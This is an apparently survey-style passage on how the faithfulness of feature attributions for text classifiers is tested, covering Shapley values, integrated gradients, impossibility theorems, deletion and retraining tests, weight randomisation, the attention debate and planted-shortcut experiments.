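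"Unpredictable" gets a score of 0 even though the classifier uses it. The word lowers the probability by 0.20 on its own and raises it by 0.20 next to "comedy", and the two effects cancel. The dummy axiom guarantees that an ignored word scores 0, but not that a word scoring 0 was ignored. *Null importance* (2026) analyses such cancellations and shows that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the choice of v.

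Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the uniqueness result meaningless in practice because researchers use so many versions of v. In one version, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output over data that share the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to a model that computes y² and ignores its other input, x. In nearly all of their invented data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one rare case, x and y are both 5 and the output is 25. Knowing that x is 5 is enough to identify this case, so x raises the expected output as much as y does, and each gets half of the 22.5 difference. Because v depends on x, this credit satisfies the dummy axiom for v, even though it violates the axiom for the model. The common SHAP software avoids this problem by averaging over the absent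 features as if they were independent of the present ones, but it then runs the model on combinations that may never occur in real data.

Two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first number, because that number stays smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output remains 0 until both numbers have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

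Attribution methods that satisfy completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity can disagree less as models become more nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that these axioms together force the scores of a linear model to equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline. For smooth models, and under a continuity condition on the method, they bound the deviation from that formula by a multiple of the model's greatest curvature. They consider completeness and sensitivity (b) too restrictive and keep only linearity in their own framework.

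### Input invariance

Zero often seems a natural baseline, but its meaning can depend on the data's encoding. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a further axiom, input invariance. Under this axiom, a change of encoding that does not affect the model must not affect the explanation.

Their test uses two networks. The second receives every input with a constant vector m added, and its first layer has a bias that cancels the addition:

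b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the biases in the first layer. The two networks had the same weights, predictions and gradients, and both were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients gave the same heat-maps for both networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline did not. Integrated gradients did give matching heat-maps when the baseline was a black image, meaning the lowest pixel value in each encoding. It failed even with that baseline when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of adding the same number to every pixel.

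The single-input network from above shows the cause. If we subtract 1 from every input and adjust the bias to compensate, the old input 2 becomes 1, and a baseline of 0 now corresponds to the old value 1, where the output had already reached its maximum. Integrated gradients then gives a score of 0 instead of 1, although the prediction is the same. If the baseline also moves, from 0 to −1, the score is 1 again. The formula alone is therefore not at fault, and a defender of integrated gradients can say that the test only catches careless rules for choosing a baseline.

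That defence is harder to apply to text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, although they acknowledge that it does not correspond to any valid input. BERT adds a position vector to each word embedding, so a developer could add a constant vector to every word embedding and subtract it from every position vector without changing any prediction. The zero embedding would then represent something different. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) raises the same objection to all-zero baselines for Shapley values, since the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

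### The impossibility theorem

People usually want to learn more from an attribution than how a total is divided among the features. For example, they may want to know whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot in general be relied on to answer such questions.

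The theorem concerns one feature j of an input x, and two hypotheses about how the output varies while that feature stays within a distance δ of its value xⱼ. One hypothesis might be that the output rises, the other that it falls. The theorem has these conditions:

- The method is complete, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
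- The feature can take every value in some interval that extends beyond xⱼ ± δ on both sides, and the baseline distribution has positive probability inside this interval but outside xⱼ ± δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For either hypothesis, it contains every function that behaves as the hypothesis states near xⱼ, whatever the other features are, and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

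The conclusion is that every test which uses only the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability that the test correctly keeps the first hypothesis, taken over all models that fit that hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the test correctly switches to the second hypothesis, taken over all models that fit the second. A coin flip scores ½ on both, which reaches the limit, so no test based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

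Completeness is the main reason a feature's score can fail to show how the model behaves near the input. For example, three functions of a single feature x all go from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2. At the input, the ReLU example is flat, x/2 is rising, and a function that climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then comes down is falling. Completeness gives x a score of 1 in all three cases. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with more features too, a rich class of models contains one for every combination of score and local behaviour.

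The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes even though it violates sensitivity (a).

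The guarantee covers the worst model in the class, and attributions might be more reliable for trained models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for between 25% and 50% of the curves. In experiments on tables and images, they also found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar result for SAE latents, where SHAP values moderately tracked the size of causal effects but barely tracked their direction.

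The theorem applies less directly to text than to images. The proof assumes continuous features and, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. It therefore covers the numbers in an embedding, but not a word that can only be present or absent. The score of 0 for "unpredictable" shows that similar mistakes are still possible for such words.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

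*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines informativeness by how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. The definition starts with all the functions that give the observed prediction and keeps only those that would receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the original set. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

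By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for data that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can produce the same SHAP values and still fit any labels on the rest of the data. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited. Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but they become informative when the gradient is bounded and cannot change too quickly.

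Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of complex models convey no tangible information unless the developer also discloses something else, such as how simple the model is or how stable the explanation is for similar inputs. This conclusion goes further than their proofs. An explanation can count as uninformative in the proofs even if it rules out many functions, as long as the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as the full set could, and a trained language model is not an arbitrary function. Their results, which are about tabular data, do show that the usefulness of an attribution depends on what people already know about the model.

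Another obstacle is collinearity, where features vary together, as near-synonyms may in a set of reviews. Equally accurate models can then rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions. If a developer retrains a classifier and it comes to rely on another word, a faithful ranking has to change, so it cannot be stable.

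### From axioms to faithfulness

Proving that a method satisfies an axiom rules out a particular kind of error for every model the proof covers. With integrated gradients, apart from numerical error, a word the model ignores gets a score of zero, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Whether this makes the scores faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness, which the axioms cannot settle. For example, implementation invariance requires the same scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, even if they reason differently. This is correct if an explanation should match the model's behaviour, as Shanklin and colleagues want. But if it should match the reasoning process, as Jacovi and Goldberg want, the axiom prevents the scores from showing that the networks reason differently.

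The baseline also needs a separate justification, based on the comparison that users care about, and so does any inference from a score to what the model would do. Sundararajan and colleagues supported their method with examples as well as proofs. They reported that its scores for a translation system "make intuitive sense", with the German "Morgen" attributed mostly to "morning", but such examples are evidence only that the scores are plausible.

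Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then answering it by running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. For the two-word review, with blanks in place of absent words, four runs cover every combination and show the reversal that the score of 0 does not reflect. A full-length review has far too many combinations to try them all, so a developer has to choose which words to remove and what to put in their place.

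## Deleting words and retraining models to test faithfulness

If an explanation identifies the words that mattered to a prediction, removing those words should change the prediction. Most tests of faithfulness for attributions and rationales rely on this idea. They require only a model that researchers can run again on altered text, not a correct explanation for comparison. Their weakness is that the prediction may change because the alteration damaged the text, not because an important word is missing.

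### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Besides its scores for agreement with human highlights, ERASER has two deletion scores that many later papers use. DeYoung and colleagues define them as

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here m(x) is the probability the model gives its predicted label for the full text x, r is the set of highlighted words, and x \ r is the text without them. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

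Suppose an explanation of the film review highlights only "best". In this invented case, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.91 to 0.55 without "best" and is 0.86 when "best" is the only word left:

comprehensiveness = 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36

sufficiency = 0.91 − 0.86 = 0.05

The word alone is almost enough for the prediction, but the other words keep the probability above one half when it is deleted. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that deleting the words that supposedly supported the model's answer made the model more confident.

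For an attribution, someone must decide how many of the top words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues use the average length of the human rationales in each data set. To depend less on one cut-off, they also average over several, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1/6) × Σ [m(x) − m(x \ rₖ)], for k = 0 to 5

The set r₀ is empty, and r₁ to r₅ contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. In a review of 774 tokens, these sets contain about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. If removing them lowered the probability by 0.05, 0.15, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.40, the AOPC would be 1.20 / 6 = 0.20. Sufficiency can be averaged the same way.

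It is hard to tell whether 0.20 is good without a comparison, so the benchmark also reports the result of ranking the tokens at random. These are some of its AOPC scores:

| Data set | Score | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
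| e-SNLI | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention supported the prediction less well than random words did. Attention also had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven data sets. LIME did well on most of them, but it has an advantage in this test because it computes its scores by running the model on texts with missing words.

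### Why a drop may not show importance

Deleting "best" from the film review leaves "the year 's and most unpredictable comedy". A classifier trained on real reviews may lose confidence because this text is odd. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues raised this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Machine learning normally assumes that a model's inputs will resemble its training data, and texts with deleted words violate that assumption.

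Their experiment with images shows how large the effect can be. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, recognised 76.68% of the test photographs in the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information that a classifier needs, but the original network could not use it.

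Text classifiers have the same problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, studied RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. In their first stage of training, both models learn to guess words hidden behind a special mask token. Usually only 12% or 15% of the tokens are hidden, but a deletion test may hide all of them. After ordinary training as classifiers, RoBERTa models did worse on fully masked texts than they would have by always guessing the most common label.

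Comparing an explanation's deletions with random ones removes part of the problem, since random deletions also produce odd text. But the explanation's deletions could damage the grammar more than random ones would, for example if it picks one word out of every phrase. The explanation would then look more faithful than it is.

### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to train a new model on the altered data, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has these steps:

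1. Train a model and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the test images, altered in the same way. A faster fall in accuracy means a better ranking.

They repeated the training five times for each setting and tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs. As baselines they included a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the trained model. Three methods had appeared to work without retraining but did no better than the random ranking with it: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of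 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

ROAR retrains the model, so it no longer tests the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. To support the procedure, they used artificial data with 16 features, all of which share a source of noise but only four of which carry information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which should be the worst possible order. Without retraining, a linear model quickly lost accuracy, which made this order look good, but with retraining it kept its accuracy until all 12 were gone.

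However, the best linear model for these data uses the uninformative features to subtract the shared noise from the informative ones. The original model therefore depended on them, and a faithful explanation should not give them a score of zero. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 uninformative features are not needed to predict the label, but it does not show that the original model ignored them.

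A better ROAR score doesn't always mean a more informative explanation. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heat-maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, but it often improved the score. Blurrier heat-maps tended to score better. This may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, according to Hooker and colleagues, appeared to remove whole objects while other methods removed more scattered pixels.

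### Recursive ROAR for redundant words

Redundancy, which is common in text, causes another difficulty. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the model relies on "great", a faithful explanation may give "liked" a low score. ROAR then masks "great" and perhaps "movie", but a retrained model can still recognise the sentiment from "liked". Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful explanation looks unfaithful.

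Recursive ROAR recomputes the explanation at every step. After masking the top 10% of the tokens, the researchers train a new model on the masked texts, compute new importance scores from that model and mask another 10%. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method should now rank that word highly. The researchers mask words instead of deleting them because the length of a text can be a clue to its label.

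They summarise the results with the relative area between curves (RACU). One curve shows performance as more of the tokens that the explanation ranks highest disappear, and the other shows performance as random tokens disappear:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with every token masked)

Suppose accuracy is 90% on the full texts and 50% with everything masked. With half of the tokens masked, accuracy is 80% if they are chosen at random and 60% if they are chosen using the explanation. The area between the random and explanation curves is 0.10, and the area between the random curve and the 50% line is 0.25, so RACU is 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%. A score of 0 means the explanation is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

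Madsen and colleagues tested attention and three gradient methods on eight data sets. They used RoBERTa and a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They omitted attention for RoBERTa because it has many sets of attention weights and no single agreed way to combine them. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Data set | Method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
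|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Attention | 29.8 | – |
| IMDB film reviews | Gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Attention | 36.5 | – |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 artificial stories | Attention | 77.7 | – |
| bAbI-3 artificial stories | Gradient | 73.0 | 34.0 |
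| bAbI-3 artificial stories | Integrated gradients | 25.9 | −27.9 |

On the sentence pairs, integrated gradients did worse than random for the LSTM but was the best method for RoBERTa. The researchers conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method for general use. The results also show that the axioms of integrated gradients guarantee little in practice. Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, yet the plain gradient did clearly better on several data sets.

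Retraining can also leak the label. If the word "bad" strongly suggests a negative review, the procedure masks it in the negative reviews but may leave it in the positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. In one case, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly after 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

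The procedure also requires many training runs, roughly 50 to test one method on one data set with ten steps and five repetitions. Because every step involves new models, the result describes what to expect from an architecture trained on a task, not from one particular model. A bank, for example, could not use it to test whether the explanations of its own classifier are faithful.

### Models trained to accept masks

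Madsen, Reddy and Chandar prepare the model for the test during fine-tuning. Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, it draws a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens. Because the classifier has learned from texts with any amount of masking, researchers can mask the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure the effect on the deployed classifier without retraining it.

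On 16 data sets, masked fine-tuning did not lower RoBERTa's performance on intact texts. When every token was hidden, the classifiers did about as well as always guessing the most common label, which is the best one can expect when only the text's length is left. Madsen and colleagues also checked whether masked texts were still unlike those the model was trained on. They recorded the model's internal activity on randomly masked texts, then used a statistical test to check whether its activity on texts masked according to an explanation was unusual by comparison. Only classifiers with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, though a few data sets failed when every token was hidden. The researchers attribute those failures to the test, which was based on few fully masked texts. Passing does not prove that masked texts resemble the training data, since a statistical test cannot show that there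 is no difference.

They then measured nine attribution methods with the recursive procedure. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, the gradient reached a RACU of 40.4% and integrated gradients without signs reached 45.3%. With Recursive ROAR, the two methods scored 26.1% and 32.9%, although the classifiers were different. Methods that mask words to compute their scores did better. Leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and records the change in the classifier's output, reached 171.3% when it kept the signs. Scores can exceed 100% because the signs show which words support the right label, and removing only those words pushes the classifier towards the wrong one. For example, masking "never" in a review that calls a comedy "never dull" leaves "dull", which suggests a negative review.

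The highest score, 187.3%, came from a search for the masking order that damages performance most. Since the search maximises the measure, the result is not independent evidence of faithfulness. It shows how faithful an explanation can be if one accepts that faithfulness means damage to performance under masking.

Developers also have to adopt the approach before they train the classifier, so they cannot use it to test a model that somebody else has already finished. Training takes up to roughly twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial data sets some runs failed to converge. Researchers cannot directly check whether masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, because the measure isn't valid for the ordinary models needed for comparison.

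### Raising the scores without better explanations

Deletion scores can also mislead when developers try to improve them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised ERASER's scores without changing the explanations of ordinary texts. They put a wrapper around a BERT classifier that uses a second BERT model to detect whether a text is intact, contains only the highlighted words or has had them removed. The wrapper passes intact texts to the original classifier. If only the highlighted words are left, it outputs a probability of 1 for the label they explain, and if they have been removed, it outputs 0.

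For the film review, a perfect wrapper would still give the full text 0.91. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.36 to 0.91 − 0 = 0.91, and sufficiency would improve from 0.05 to 0.91 − 1 = −0.09. In the experiment with full-length film reviews, the explanation was the top 10% of the tokens, and comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
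| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 on one data set but fell by up to 1.5 points on two others, because the second model sometimes misclassified intact texts as altered. Random highlights with the wrapper scored higher than LIME without it.

The wrapped classifier depends on the highlighted words only when a text has words missing, and no user will submit such a text. Even if the scores correctly describe how its output collapses without those words, they don't describe how it handles the texts users submit. The trick requires control over both the model and the explanation, so it is a serious problem for a leaderboard where teams submit both, and a smaller one for a researcher who compares several methods on a fixed model.

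Training on masked texts does not prevent all such tricks. EVAL-X, another measure that Hsia and colleagues examined, is designed for two-part systems like ERASER's film review classifier, in which the first part selects words and may encode the answer in its selection, for instance by choosing a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". To detect this, EVAL-X trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can recover the correct label from the selected words. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's answer and selected the words in the text most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the separate model reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the classifier's own 92.5% to pass. The selected words were good evidence for the label, but the selection used nothing about the classifier except its answer.

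### Comparing scores across models

Deletion scores are hard to compare between models even when nobody manipulates them. Hsia and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness cannot exceed the model's original confidence. Suppose another classifier gives the film review a probability of only 0.60, which falls to 0.35 without "best". Its explanation scores 0.25, against 0.36 for the first classifier. If "best" is the most influential word for both classifiers, the two explanations have identified it equally well, and the difference in scores comes from the classifiers.

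Redundancy has a similar effect. If either of two words is enough for a classifier's prediction, deleting one of them barely changes the prediction, so a developer comparing this classifier with a less robust one could wrongly conclude that the more robust classifier's explanations are worse.

Normalising AOPC can correct for this. For each model and text, theeventual score is rescaled so that the lowest AOPC any ordering of the words would give becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For the short film review, 256 runs of the classifier are enough to find both limits, but a long review needs an approximate search. Normalised scores are easier to compare, but they don't solve the problem of unfamiliar text, because the limits also depend on the model's outputs for texts with missing words.

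### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, instead of deleting parts of the input, and checked whether the explanation changed. A heat-map that looks the same afterwards can't be explaining what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heat-maps before and after. It also trained a network on shuffled labels until the network had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat-maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Heat-maps from plain gradients changed in both checks. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random. They resembled the output of an edge detector,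 which uses no trained model.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heat-maps. The shape of a bird was still visible after they randomised several layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. But when they compared the pixel rankings with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. People who judge such heat-maps by eye could therefore mistake an untrained network's heat-maps for real explanations.

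*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusion that guided backpropagation fails the check, finding that the outcome depends on the images and the task. In its experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and both it and the plain gradient passed the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also finds that results vary with how the random weights are drawn.

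Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would produce a different heat-map for every model. The plain gradient passed the check but did no better than random in ROAR.

### The dispute over attention

Studies disagree most about whether attention is faithful. The dispute mainly concerns LSTM classifiers, which turn each word into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that also reflects the surrounding words. Attention assigns each hidden state a weight, and the classifier predicts from the weighted sum.

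Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations in their 2019 paper "Attention is not Explanation". They found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They also kept a trained classifier fixed and searched, separately for each text, for very different attention weights that barely changed its prediction. Such weights were easy to find. They argued that if a classifier gives the same answer whether it attends to "brilliant" or to "by", its attention cannot faithfully explain the answer.

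Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. The classifier learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so it might never produce the weights that an experimenter inserts by hand. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and they proposed four tests.

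They first made all the attention weights equal. On two sets of news articles this barely changed the classifier's performance (F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). They excluded these data sets because attention weights can't explain much if the classifier doesn't need them. Next, they trained the same classifier from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little for short film reviews but a great deal for patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records, so large changes in attention are less surprising for those patients.

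The third test used the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On IMDB reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The LSTM's attention evidently picks out informative words.

Finally, they trained a complete rival classifier to give the same predictions with different attention, by minimising

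TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ × KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD measures the difference between the two classifiers' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the second difference counts. On IMDB, one rival classifier had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its attention differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.693. However, the simpler network had an F1 score of only 0.700 when guided by the rival's attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that alternative attention exists for some tasks, but that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easy it is to find. Madsen and colleagues later described the experiment as showing that attention cannot change much without a loss in performance, but the IMDB result contradicts this.

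In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weights to zero one after another until the classifier changed its decision. This often took many removals, and removing weights in an order based on gradients usually changed the decision sooner. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the test and found that an ordinary LSTM also needed many removals on several tasks. But a few removals were enough for the ordinary LSTM on question answering and for LSTMs modified to make their hidden states less similar.

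Attention came last of three methods on comprehensiveness in ERASER, but in Recursive ROAR it was among the best on most data sets. These results conflict less than they seem. Zeroing an attention weight removes a hidden state, which may contain information about several words, while masking removes a word from the input. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that attention shows how much each hidden state counts in the sum, but that the LSTM can mix information from different words or move it before attention applies. A rival classifier can attend to "by" if it has stored the sentiment of "brilliant" in that word's hidden state. The simpler network does not mix information this way, so its F1 scores show that the attended words are informative about the label, but not that the LSTM used them.

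Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Because different attention weights can produce similar predictions, nobody can assume that attention reliably shows which words a classifier used, although it may do so for a particular classifier. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more practical objection by Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers worry about attention when other attribution methods are available. One answer from the Recursive ROAR experiments is that attention requires no extra computation and concentrates on fewer words, which makes it easier to read.

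### Deletion tests for generative models

Almost all of these results come from classifiers that choose among a few labels, but most language models in use today write text. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers have recently adapted attribution methods to such models and to outputs of many tokens. The tests are harder to adapt. Comprehensiveness requires the probability of one label, so researchers must first decide what counts as a change in a written answer. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest using existing metrics for comparing texts, such as those for translations and summaries.

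Retraining a very large model for every step of ROAR is impractical, and users of a commercial model cannot retrain it. Masked fine-tuning relies on the masks used to pretrain BERT and RoBERTa, but models that predict the next word are not pretrained with masks. Madsen and colleagues propose either adding masks to these models' training or telling a model in its instructions that parts of the text may be redacted. The second option needs no access to the weights, but it assumes that the model treats a redacted word as missing information and does not infer what it was.

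Simple deletion is still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a legal case and explains each prediction by how much attention the model gives to each sentence. The paper tests these explanations by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the predictions change. A case description is still grammatical without one of its sentences, so it is probably a less unusual input for the model than a sentence with a word missing. It may still differ from the complete descriptions in the training data, especially if the missing sentence states what the defendant did.

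## Tests in which the right explanation is known by construction

Deletion tests alter the text to find out what a model relied on, but the alteration itself can change the prediction. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the model, training data or prompt so that they know part of the correct explanation in advance. They can't write gold labels for an ordinary network, but if they add a telltale word to the training data, they know which word an explanation should highlight.

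### Models simple enough to read

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains an early test of this kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs. They limited each classifier to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it had used. Each explanation method then selected up to ten words, and they scored it by recall, the share of the words the classifier had used that the method also selected.

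LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which keeps removing the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output.

Recall doesn't penalise wrong words. If a classifier used only four words of a review, a list of ten that included those four would get full recall, even though the other six had no effect. LIME also has an advantage with logistic regression, because the model that LIME fits is linear too. The decision trees were a fairer test. But both classifiers ignored word order, so the result is weak evidence about networks that process words in context.

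### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested explanations of BERT and an LSTM, which nobody can read directly. They taught each network a rule of their own and checked whether attribution methods would reveal it. The procedure has these steps:

1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the data, and a rule by which they determine the label.
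2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Adding these copies makes the data set 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Check whether each attribution method ranks the invented tokens at the top.

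They used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In another, the token affects the label only if a second token is also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determines the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". This review gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, it would keep its positive label.

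Models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate on the shortcut texts, and models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, so the first group must have used the planted tokens. The check is less complete for the two-token rules because all the test texts contain both tokens. A model that looked only at whichever token came first would also get every ordered pair right. The training data discourage this because they include texts with only one of the tokens and an unchanged label.

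The main score is precision, the share of the planted tokens among the top one or two in the ranking. These are the results for short film reviews, with LIME and integrated gradients in one of their better settings:

| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of vector) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
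| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The reviews average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would put a single planted token first about 5% of the time. Every method did better than that, but a developer using gradient × input on BERT would miss even this simple shortcut in most reviews.

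Small choices in how a method was applied had large effects. The plain gradient was nearly perfect for BERT when the researchers took the length of each token's gradient vector, but its precision was below 0.5 on every data set when they averaged the vector's components. The axioms allow both an all-zero baseline and a mask-token baseline for integrated gradients, but the method found the single token in BERT only 29% of the time with the all-zero baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended for text, and 71% of the time with the mask token.

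Bastings and colleagues also measured how far down a ranking someone must read to find every planted token. For the LSTM on a set of toxic comments, two versions of the gradient had similar precision on ordered pairs, 0.56 and 0.60, but a reader would have to read 13 tokens on average with the first and 21 with the second. All these numbers come from a single training run per model, so small differences mean little.

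### Networks that run a known program

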